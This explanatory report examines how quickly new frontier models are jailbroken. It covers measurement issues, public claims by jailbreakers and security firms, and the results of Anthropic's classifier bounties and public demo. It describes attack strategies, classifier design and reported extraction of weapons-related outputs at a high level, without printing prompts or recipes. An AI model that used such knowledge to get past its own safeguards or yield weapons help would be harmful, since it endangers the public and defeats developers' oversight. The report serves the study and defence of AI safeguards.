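# How quickly new frontier AI models are jailbroken, and what public bounties show about their defences

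## What counts as a jailbreak, and how is the time to one measured?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do something its developer built safeguards to prevent. The targets are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. A model that can explain a school chemistry lesson may also know enough to help someone make a chemical weapon, so developers try to separate the requests it should answer from those it should not. The outsiders who try to get past these safeguards include hobbyists who post their successes on social media, people who work for governments, and people who want a bounty, a payment for a jailbreak that meets stated conditions.

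No developer claims a perfect defence. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its Claude Fable 5 model, that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. But defences differ in how much work a jailbreak takes. The usual shorthand for this is time-to-jailbreak, the time from a model's release, or from the start of a test, to the first jailbreak of a stated kind. People disagree about which kind of success should count and whether to measure in days, hours of labour or dollars.

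### Refusal training and safety classifiers

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. For example, it politely refuses to write a cruel letter meant to frighten a classmate. Because the same model both decides whether to refuse and writes the answer, a prompt that disguises a harmful request can get it to comply.

A safety classifier is a separate automated system that reads inputs, outputs or internal signals and blocks those it judges harmful. For example, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says a classifier should allow a recipe for mustard but block one for mustard gas. To build a classifier, Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, has a model generate many sample prompts and answers of each kind, and trains the classifier on the samples. The accompanying paper, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025),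 also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes two classifiers used together. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the reply as the model produces it and cuts the reply off once the score passes a threshold.

Developers use both layers because refusal training alone is weak against a determined attacker. When Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts against a Claude model, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Because Anthropic was testing its own product with synthetic attacks, the figures are better evidence of the gap between the two set-ups than of what a skilled person could do. That version of the classifiers covered only chemical weapons, so refusal training still had to handle every other topic, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has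 holes and an attacker needs a path through all of them at once.

More robust safeguards also tend to produce more false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that were probably benign, a buffer it calls a "safety margin", so a programmer debugging ordinary code may have requests blocked. A long time-to-jailbreak means little without the false-positive rate, because a classifier that blocked every message would never be jailbroken.

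### Three events under one word

The mildest event that headlines call a jailbreak is a model saying something it should not, such as a slur or a threat. One screenshot is enough to prove it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies (2025) distinguishes these one-off outputs from reusable recipes for extracting harmful and accurate information. His team at AISI, a government body that tests frontier models, looks for such recipes.

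A narrow jailbreak gets the model to complete one forbidden task in useful detail but unlocks little else. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) told their human graders to disregard a reply's opening and look for specific methods, quantities or steps, because a reply can begin with an apology and still provide everything requested, or begin with "Sure" and provide nothing. Anthropic adds a less serious category, the minor jailbreak, which gets past the classifier but only for requests in the safety margin that were probably harmless anyway.

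A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Sharma and colleagues explain that developers fear this kind most because a novice trying to make a weapon cannot check the model's answers and needs specific help at nearly every step. Suppose the process has ten steps and a technique gets a good answer on each with a probability of 60%, independently. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly gaps in coverage reduce the chance of completing the whole process.

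The argument fits long procedures better than single decisive answers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* warns that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk domains. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this. It scores a cyber jailbreak on how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique covers, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. Assessors may then raise the rating if a single output is serious enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. Anthropic says there is no agreed framework for severity yet.

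Much of the contradictory news about jailbreaks comes from mixing up these events. Davies observes that breaking models looks very easy on Twitter and may look very hard in companies' own papers. Conflicting reports about the same model can both be right. Davies's team, for example, needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful categories, because the developer had concentrated its effort on biology.

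### What makes a jailbreak universal

Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ somewhat. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* defines it as one that bypasses safety measures "across many topics". Sharma and colleagues require it to work on the vast majority of queries in one specific domain, so a technique that worked only on chemistry could meet their definition but arguably not Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a technique that works regardless of the prompt, but the program pays for answers to a set of biology questions.

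In a test, the pass mark matters more than the wording. OpenAI gives its pass marks in *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, and Timm and colleagues give FAR.AI's in their report.

| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifier bounty (Sharma and colleagues) | 10, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | All 10, each with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model | One jailbreak for all questions |
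| GPT-5 bounty (OpenAI) | 10, on biology and chemistry | All 10 | One prompt, from a clean chat, without triggering moderation |
| GPT-5.5 bounty (OpenAI) | 5, on biology | All 5 | One prompt, from a clean chat, without triggering moderation |
| FAR.AI leaderboard (Timm and colleagues) | 72 in each of five domains | At least 75% of one domain, or 54 of 72 | One fixed attack, sometimes with scripted follow-ups |

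A technique that gets answers to nine questions in ten fails the first two tests but would easily meet FAR.AI's threshold. Under an "all questions" rule, the result depends on the hardest question, and Sharma and colleagues found that their questions varied widely in difficulty. Cutting the list from ten to five, as OpenAI did, should make it easier to get answers to every question if the questions are equally hard.

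By contrast, OpenAI's clean-chat rule makes its challenge harder than a real attack. The attacker must start a new conversation and use the same prompt for every question, whereas a real attacker has no reason to stick to one prompt. OpenAI recognised this by offering a second prize of $10,000 to the first team to get all ten questions answered with several prompts, compared with $25,000 for doing it with one. Even if nobody wins the larger prize, an attacker may still have been able to get all ten answers.

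The result also depends on how detailed an answer must be to count. Anthropic's first bounty paid for answers half as detailed as an unrestricted model's, while *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on a later version of the system, counts an attack as universal only if all eight of its target answers are comparable in detail to an undefended model's. Fewer attacks meet a stricter requirement, which makes the defence look stronger. FAR.AI uses automated graders to score each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful content. Timm and colleagues checked these graders against human labels and found that they missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, so the published counts are more likely too low than too high. The graders did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

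Even with a fixed pass mark, organisers may have to judge what kind of jailbreak an entrant used. Four entrants cleared all eight levels of a public demo that Anthropic ran in February 2025, but the company ruled that only one had used a universal jailbreak.

### Four ways to measure the effort

Calendar time since release is the easiest measure to collect, since it needs only two dates. It measures how long the public had access to a model before anyone announced a way around its safeguards. It doesn't measure how many people tried, how hard they worked or whether anyone had succeeded earlier and kept quiet. A model can therefore go indefinitely without an announced jailbreak because nobody is trying to find one.

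Expert hours, the working time a skilled tester needs to find a jailbreak, are a closer measure of the defence's strength. Davies uses this measure and calls it "a pretty rough metric". One of his team's quickest results, about ten minutes, came from a public attack the testers already knew, so the figure leaves out the time somebody else had spent developing that attack. Testers also improve with practice, so if a team needs five hours to jailbreak both last year's model and this year's, the defence has probably become stronger.

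Participant-hours are the total time that everyone in a bounty or contest spent working, which organisers have to estimate. For Anthropic's first bounty, Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into fixed blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each person had used the system, and calibrated the totals against a survey of participants. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is near the bottom of that range. They caution that participants may have overstated their hours. The total also counts an hour of a newcomer's work the same as an hour of a specialist's.

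A jailbreak found in a contest would probably take longer to find outside one. In its February 2025 demo, Anthropic gave participants an automatic grader and left the classifiers unchanged throughout. A real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to learn whether they worked, while the developer watched for suspicious accounts and updated its defences.

A measure in money can refer to the attacker's cost or the developer's prize. FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would spend, on average, drawing attacks at random from FAR.AI's toolkit until one met the 75% mark. Where it finds no universal jailbreak, it gives a statistical lower bound. This puts every model on one scale, and the results differ by more than a hundredfold. But Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and according to the post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the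 figures are not market prices. They could also fall because a developer cut the price of using its model without changing the safeguards.

Prizes are harder to interpret. OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. An unclaimed prize may mean that the task is too hard, that the pay is too low for the people who could do it, or that those people don't want to sign the confidentiality agreement.

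### How the size of the crowd changes the answer

The number of days it takes to jailbreak a model depends on how many people are trying, as well as on how strong its defences are. Suppose, as an invented example, that a jailbreak takes 3,000 hours of work on average. If 300 people each work six hours a day, they would need under two days. Three people working at the same pace against the same model and safeguards would need about 167 days.

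Suppose the developer then doubles the strength of the defence, to 6,000 hours, while the crowd grows from 300 people to 900. The crowd now works 5,400 hours a day and gets through in about 27 hours, down from 40. Someone who looked only at the elapsed time would conclude that the safeguards had become worse. The time to a jailbreak can also lengthen without any improvement in a model's defences if attackers lose interest in it.

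Counting hours of work removes this distortion, but the result still depends on luck. If every hour has the same one-in-3,000 chance of success, a jailbreak takes 3,000 hours on average, but about 37% of 3,000-hour contests would end without one. Going 3,000 hours without a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the true average is higher than 3,000. It is decent evidence that the average is at least about 1,000, because a defence with a 1,000-hour average would last 3,000 hours only about one time in twenty.

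The example also assumes that every hour is spent trying something new. Three hundred strangers are likely to begin with the same well-known tricks, so their first day may achieve far less than 1,800 hours spent on separate ideas would. Three experts who share notes waste less time repeating each other's work.

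## How soon after release have public jailbreakers claimed success?

Public jailbreakers, the people and firms outside a developer who announce their jailbreaks openly, have often claimed success within a day of a model's release and sometimes within an hour. Adversa AI, a security firm, says in *Universal LLM Jailbreak* that it published the first jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-4 two hours after the model's public release in March 2023. No independent check of that figure was found, nor any reliable timing for ChatGPT, released in November 2022, or GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

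The delays claimed in 2025 and 2026 are not clearly longer than earlier ones. This is weak evidence that three years of work on safeguards has failed to slow jailbreakers, because the delay before the first public claim depends little on how strong a model's safeguards are, and most of the claims are hard to check.

### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known public jailbreaker calls himself Pliny the Liberator. He is anonymous, and the podcast Latent Space altered his voice in *Jailbreaking AGI*. Its hosts credit him with jailbreaking every frontier model. He also leads BT6, a group of 28 "white-hat" hackers, who break into systems to expose flaws rather than exploit them. According to the podcast, he turned down a challenge from Anthropic, so his own announcements remain the main evidence of what he can do.

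Those announcements usually come soon after a release. OpenAI released GPT-OSS, a pair of models that anyone can download and run, on 5 August 2025. By the next day, Pliny had posted a "JAILBREAK ALERT" on X. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025) reproduces the post, which lists what he says he obtained: meth, Molotov, VX (a nerve agent) and malware. OpenAI had run what it called standard tests of refusals and jailbreak resistance, and said the new models did about as well as its earlier o4-mini. It had also opened a $500,000 challenge for researchers who found new risks in the models, but Pliny announced his results publicly without going through it first.

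The four words cover very different levels of danger. A petrol bomb is crude and well documented, but revealing a usable route to VX would be a serious failure. The post doesn't say how complete any of the answers were. GPT-OSS is also an unusually easy target, because anyone who downloads it can alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Davies says that safeguards have improved much less for models like this, because attackers can remove the guardrails altogether. A jailbreak of GPT-OSS is therefore weak evidence about models that run only on a company's own servers.

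### Claims from security firms

OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after GPT-OSS, using a new kind of safety training called safe completion, which teaches the model to give as much help as it safely can rather than simply refuse. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* notes that in OpenAI's own comparisons, GPT-5 responded more safely to malicious prompts than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse.

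Tenable, a cybersecurity company, said it had jailbroken GPT-5 24 hours after the model's release and obtained detailed instructions for a Molotov cocktail. Two other firms, SPLX and NeuralTrust, had exposed jailbreaks by the day after release, according to United Nations University's *AI Social Engineering*. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers jailbreak GPT-5 with multi-turn Echo Chamber storytelling* (2025) covered NeuralTrust's work on 11 August, so dating the jailbreak from that story would overstate the delay by about three days.

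OpenAI's comparison and the firms' announcements can both be right. A developer's benchmark measures how a model responds to a set of malicious prompts, whereas a firm needs only one successful attack to claim a jailbreak. If GPT-5 resisted 99 attacks in 100 and o3 resisted 90, GPT-5 would be a large improvement, but somebody could still announce a jailbreak of it on its first day.

United Nations University concludes from the GPT-5 announcements that models may become easier to manipulate as their reasoning improves. The timing can't support that, since Adversa AI claimed to have jailbroken the much less capable GPT-4 in two hours. In a competition that Davies's institute ran with the security company Grey Swan AI, however, more capable models tended to be a little harder to jailbreak. The relationship was weak, and scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about a tenth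 of the variation in robustness.

The fastest recent claims come from AIM Intelligence, a Seoul company that sells automated attack testing and guardrails to businesses. Its press release, *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026), says the company's team got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 within 30 minutes of the model's release, and had earlier beaten the filters on Google's Gemini 3 Pro in under five minutes.

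These two figures may not measure the same thing. AIM counts the 30 minutes from the release of Opus 4.6. The five minutes seem to be time spent on the jailbreak, because AIM doesn't say how long after Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025 its team began. So the figures can't show that Gemini was six times easier to jailbreak. AIM also announced the Opus result five days after the date it gives for the model's release, so the 30-minute figure depends on the firm's own timekeeping, whereas a post on X has a timestamp.

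The press release gives little evidence for such serious claims. For Gemini, AIM describes a satirical presentation that the model wrote about its own failure, titled "Jailbroken Fool Gemini 3", which is embarrassing for Google but not dangerous. For Opus, AIM says it obtained detailed instructions for making sarin and smallpox, and elsewhere mentions anthrax. AIM names no outside expert who checked the instructions and includes no reply from Anthropic.

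AIM notes that, by Anthropic's own account, Opus 4.6 refused only 14% of queries about AI safety research, down from about 60%. AIM says this change made a "near-universal" jailbreak possible. That may be right, but AIM doesn't report testing the technique on an earlier Claude model to show that it failed before the change. Many of the refusals that disappeared were presumably false positives, since Anthropic made the change to help legitimate researchers.

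For a partial comparison, the independent researcher Barton-Cooper (2026), in *From safety research prompt to cross-model universal*, tested his own universal jailbreak on 23 models with 179 questions about weapons and cyberattacks. It never got a full-marks answer from Opus 4.6. This shows that the model could withstand an attack that worked on many others, but it doesn't refute AIM, which may have used a different technique. Google's models did much worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a close relative of the model AIM tested, answered 26 of the 29 questions about cyberattacks when Barton-Cooper turned its step-by-step reasoning off or down, and 19 when he turned it up. These results make AIM's claim about Gemini easier to believe, although nobody can confirm the five-minute figure.

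### The claims of 2025 and 2026

The table lists these claims alongside Pliny's claim about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic rejected in a statement to SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). "Neither found" means that we found no independent check of the claim and no reply from the developer.

| Model and release | Claimant | Claimed delay | What the claimant reports obtaining | Independent check or developer's reply |
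|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 5 August 2025 | Pliny | By the next day | Material on meth, Molotov cocktails, VX and malware | Neither found |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Tenable | 24 hours | Instructions for a Molotov cocktail | Neither found |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | SPLX and NeuralTrust | By the next day | Step-by-step instructions, in NeuralTrust's case | Neither found |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | AIM Intelligence | Under five minutes, apparently of working time | A satirical presentation about the model's own failure | Neither found |
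| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AIM Intelligence | 30 minutes | Instructions for sarin, smallpox and anthrax | Neither found |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Pliny | "Shortly after" release | Information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation | No independent check found. Anthropic said that some outputs came from elsewhere and the rest was public information |

No similar announcement turned up for five later models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in July, as Sol became public, that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks within hours. The lack of a public claim about Sol therefore doesn't show that its defences were strong.

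OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical" in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, and says that it significantly strengthened the model's protections for that reason. Repeated searches found no public claim by early October that anyone had jailbroken Astra. The stronger safeguards may explain this, but people who found a way through may also have kept it private, or a claim may have drawn too little attention for the searches to find it. The evidence is weaker still for Opus 5.5 and Argon, because their developers announced them only in late September and the search for claims about them was much briefer.

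### The technique Pliny kept back

On 24 July 2026 Pliny said he had a technique that worked on all models and that he was withholding it. No later disclosure, independent test or fix is known.

Pliny's claim could be true. Davies said in December 2025 that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried, although he didn't say that any single technique worked on them all. Barton-Cooper cites an earlier case in which the security firm HiddenLayer used one template to get past the safeguards of every major frontier model of the time. But "works on all models" could mean that every model can be made to explain how to make a petrol bomb, or that every model can be made to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Only the second would be an emergency, and it is unclear from Pliny's statement which he meant.

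Withholding a dangerous technique is sensible, since publishing it would give it to criminals as well as developers. Outside checks can still be possible, though. Barton-Cooper also withheld his prompt, but he sent it to the developers he could reach and offered an unredacted account to AI safety institutes. He published his success rates for each model, including the failures. Pliny could let a trusted tester choose the questions and publish only the score. Until he allows some such check, outsiders can't tell how much his claim should worry them.

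### Why the claims come so fast

More people try to jailbreak a major release, which shortens the time to the first claimed success regardless of how strong the safeguards are. At least three firms, in addition to any hobbyists, tried to jailbreak GPT-5 within about a day of its release.

A developer has to defend every forbidden topic, but a jailbreaker who wants something to post can try them all and publish the first success. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has 20 forbidden topics and that well-known techniques have a 10% chance of working on each, independently. The chance that they work on at least one topic is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If the developer halves the chance for each topic to 5%, the overall chance is still about 64%, so most releases would still produce a first-day announcement.

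Developers defend some topics more heavily than others, which is why Davies's team found biology so much harder to jailbreak than other topics. If a company made its biology safeguards ten times stronger, the first public jailbreak would arrive just as soon, because it would be about something else.

Jailbreakers also rarely start from nothing. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, keeps a catalogue of techniques that have worked before and tests them all on each new model at release. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of these techniques worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor, Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5. Someone with the whole catalogue could have announced a jailbreak of each model on its first day. The three announcements would have looked much the same, even though the number of working techniques fell by more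 than 90% between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.

That fall is encouraging, but the exact numbers should be read with caution. The count for Fable 5 is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to the model before finishing its tests. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue at each test or explain what an answer had to contain for a technique to count as working. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in this kind of testing, because it sells a scanner for it. A developer can block known techniques without getting better at stopping new ones, so the fall may overstate how much harder Fable 5 was for an inventive attacker to jailbreak.

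People can jailbreak models by combining techniques that developers already know about separately. Barton-Cooper found his universal jailbreak in September 2025 almost by accident, while producing training data for a safety project. He got it working reliably on one model in two or three hours, then took about three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four frontier models of the time. He later discovered that other researchers had already described every technique in it. Pliny independently developed a similar approach and used it on GPT-5.2.

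Once a technique like this exists, trying it on a new model takes minutes, so the claimed delay leaves out most of the work, which is developing the technique. But old techniques can stop working. With extended reasoning off, Barton-Cooper's jailbreak got full-marks answers to about 99% of his questions from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and to 20% from its successor, Kimi K3. With extended reasoning on, K3 gave no full-marks answers.

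### Why they are weak evidence

People who publicly claim jailbreaks rarely say how often they failed. Someone who tries 200 prompts and posts the only one that worked can show the same screenshot as someone who succeeded on the first attempt, though the first is a fluke that may never work again and the second may be a serious weakness. Barton-Cooper's results are more useful because he gives success rates for each model, including the three recent Claude models that never gave him an answer that scored full marks.

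A screenshot also can't show whether the answer is correct. An error could make a recipe for sarin useless, and most people reading about it on X couldn't tell. Barton-Cooper had a biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, review some of the answers he got from Gemini and Grok models. The biologist found that the technical instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong, but that the models still gave extensive, actionable detail on especially dangerous topics. No similar review came to light for any claim in the table.

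Some apparent jailbreaks may produce answers that the model would have given anyway. When Barton-Cooper asked Opus 4.6 his 179 questions without trying to get around its safeguards, it answered 15 of them. It described almost all of these answers as well-documented public knowledge and refused to give anything more operational. Someone could put one of those 15 questions in an elaborate prompt, get an answer and sincerely believe that the prompt had worked. People who claim a jailbreak should therefore ask the plain question first and show that the model refused it.

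It can be unclear which model wrote the answer. Fable 5 automatically hands requests in sensitive areas to the older Opus 4.8. That may be why Anthropic said some of the outputs Pliny posted hadn't come from Fable 5, though SecurityWeek doesn't report where they came from.

Many claimants also benefit from announcing a jailbreak. AIM Intelligence's press release claiming critical security gaps in Opus 4.6 also advertised the company's own guardrails. Tenable and 0DIN sell security products too, and Pliny's reputation depends on his being early. These incentives don't make the claims false, and security firms do find real flaws, but a firm that failed to jailbreak a new model after a week of trying would have little reason to publicize it.

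Developers aren't neutral judges either. In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, argue that companies have an incentive to play down jailbreaks because they like to boast about how robust their models are. Companies also grade the reports they receive, often by criteria they don't publish. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic said that coaxing a model past its own refusals doesn't count as a jailbreak of its safety systems unless the attacker also gets past the classifiers and obtains meaningful help with something dangerous. That is a reasonable test of public risk, but it is much stricter than the ordinary meaning of "jailbreak", so Pliny and Anthropic could agree about every output and still disagree about whether there had been one.

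A developer's silence is even harder to interpret. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and attached evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated response. The lack of a further reply did not mean that the report was false or trivial.

The public record also omits some successful jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that elicit help with weapons of mass destruction, but entrants must sign confidentiality agreements that cover their findings. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many jailbreakers respond by publishing on X. Public claims therefore come disproportionately from people who want attention or have nowhere else to report their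 jailbreaks, while some of the most capable attackers may be bound by confidentiality agreements.

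## What did bounties on Anthropic's classifier-guarded models find?

A bounty avoids several problems with public claims, because the organiser chooses the questions, grades the answers and can count the failures. Anthropic has run bounties since 2024 on models behind its Constitutional Classifiers. Nobody earned credit for a universal jailbreak in the first one. A two-person team found one in a public demo in February 2025, and bounty hunters later found at least five more against newer versions of the system. When Anthropic published results for its next-generation classifiers in January 2026, no bounty hunter had found a universal jailbreak for them. Anthropic has published much more about the early tests than about the later ones.

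### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The "constitution" is the list of permitted and forbidden content from which Anthropic trains its classifiers. In an example about chemical weapons, Anthropic permits explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbids help with acquiring, purifying or bulk-producing restricted chemicals. Without the permitted examples, a classifier could come to treat all chemistry as suspicious. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

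A version of Claude that was not trained to refuse writes sample prompts and answers from this list. Anthropic creates more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also uses a model to generate new attacks, and it adds harmless questions from a contractor so that the classifiers learn what ordinary requests look like.

The output classifier's task is harder than the input classifier's because it has to stop a harmful answer while Claude is still writing it. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. It is trained to predict the label of a whole answer from each partial version, and is penalised for every wrong prediction.

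By the end of training, the score after t tokens is the highest probability so far, or max(p1, p2, ..., pt), because a user can't unread text that has already appeared. Later harmless tokens therefore can't lower the score. For example, if the system stops answers at 0.5 and the first three probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the answer ends at the third token.

In Anthropic's automated test, these classifiers cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The test included kinds of attack that Anthropic had kept out of the training data. No single way of altering the test questions worked on all ten. In a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is small enough to be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so chemists and students would be affected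 more than other users.

### The first bounty

The first bounty tested prototype classifiers that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Working with the bounty platform HackerOne, Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants, including professors, professional testers and newcomers. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times.

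Participants had two months and a list of ten questions. Anthropic told them how the system worked and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak answered. For most of the bounty, participants could submit a jailbreak, learn which of its answers had passed and try once more.

Participants spent over 3,000 hours and sent in 113 reports, none of which contained all ten answers at half the detail of an unrestricted model. Nine reports contained more than six. When Anthropic required full detail, no report contained more than five, and the most successful participant's reports contained six between them. So the classifiers let through a fair amount of information without failing completely. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

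One submitted report at first seemed to contain answers to every question. Anthropic traced it to a bug that let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and didn't count it. Leaving it out is fair when judging the classifier, but a criminal wouldn't care whether the classifier or another part of the system had let an answer through. By May 2025 Anthropic had come round to this view, and in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) it recognises jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. By that standard, the first bounty arguably produced a universal jailbreak.

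The bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which Anthropic calls impractically high. The bounty therefore showed that a very strict classifier could withstand thousands of hours of attack, but it couldn't show that a usable one would.

There is better evidence that the classifiers provided most of the protection. Anthropic ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different set-ups. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14% against one with refusal training, 2% once Anthropic added an input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The first figure is probably so low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. Anthropic found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that earned points for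 their length.

### Why the public demo fell

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a classifier-guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. After two days, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The demo drew 13,960 people, who spent more than 10,000 hours on it. Anthropic's headline figures of 339 participants and about 3,700 participant-hours cover only those who passed at least one level.

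Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two. On 9 February, The Decoder (2025) reported Anthropic researcher Jan Leike's announcement that someone had passed every level but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. By 13 February, Anthropic had credited one of the four with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic called another jailbreak borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the technique for some other questions. A novice who didn't already know part of the answer couldn't have done this. Anthropic decided the other two jailbreaks weren't universal under the contest's rules, but it still paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

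Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. After getting seven answers, they still needed at least three more hours of active work to get the eighth. This suggests that a "universal" technique can still need adjusting for each new question, which would slow down an attacker with dozens of questions.

The amount of work doesn't explain why participants beat the demo's defences but not the bounty's. The demo's 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours, while Anthropic's mean estimate for the bounty is 4,720. But the two tests differed in several other ways.

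The demo's classifiers were probably much less strict than the bounty prototype, which had refused almost half of all traffic. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the demo, so this is inferred from the updated chemical weapons classifiers it launched at the same time, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. A large cut in false positives would normally let more attacks through as well.

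Participants in the demo also got far more feedback than those in the bounty, most of whom had one retry per report. Demo participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer had passed, and they could keep trying. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of grading.

By Anthropic's figures, though, the demo's pass mark was higher than the bounty's on seven of the eight questions, so its grading wasn't simply more lenient. The bounty's pass mark was half the score of an unrestricted model. Anthropic also found that rerunning the grader properly would have changed only 0.26% of the results.

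The demo was open to everyone, so it could attract skilled people who had never applied for the bounty or whom Anthropic had turned down. It also had eight questions on one subject, rather than the bounty's ten questions on four subjects. Anthropic didn't vary these conditions one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the difference between one universal jailbreak and none. Chance could also account for some of the difference.

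### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the results that came later

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) opened an invitation-only bounty on updated classifiers that it hadn't yet deployed. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to answer questions about the same four kinds of weapon, and participants had until 18 May to find one. On 22 May Anthropic announced that the bounty was over but gave no result. In its safeguards report that month, it said only that it had found "several jailbreaking methods" through its bounty and other tests, and that it had effective fixes for them.

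*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, gives much fuller figures. Anthropic reports that testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It counts a vulnerability as high-risk if an attack gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Four of the attacks got all eight answers, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each.

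Anthropic doesn't name the bounty that produced these results, but it was probably the one from May 2025, since the model and reward match. If so, that bounty produced four universal jailbreaks by the standard of the first bounty, which ended with none. Anthropic's post for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions only one universal jailbreak of the earlier classifiers, apparently the one from the demo, so anyone who read only the post would think those classifiers held up considerably better than they did.

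Anthropic also tried to measure how much a jailbreak would help an attacker. It gave 24 people with science backgrounds but no experience in biology up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists then graded the plans.

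The people with the unrestricted model did significantly better than everyone else. Those with the jailbreak did about as well as those with only the internet, although they had an extra day because of technical problems. The jailbreak had apparently made the model's answers much less useful. But groups of eight are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming the result holds for every jailbreak.

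Some jailbreaks harm a model's performance more than others. Anthropic tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that do less damage.

### The standing bounty

When the Claude 3.7 Sonnet bounty ended, Anthropic moved its participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic applied these protections as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

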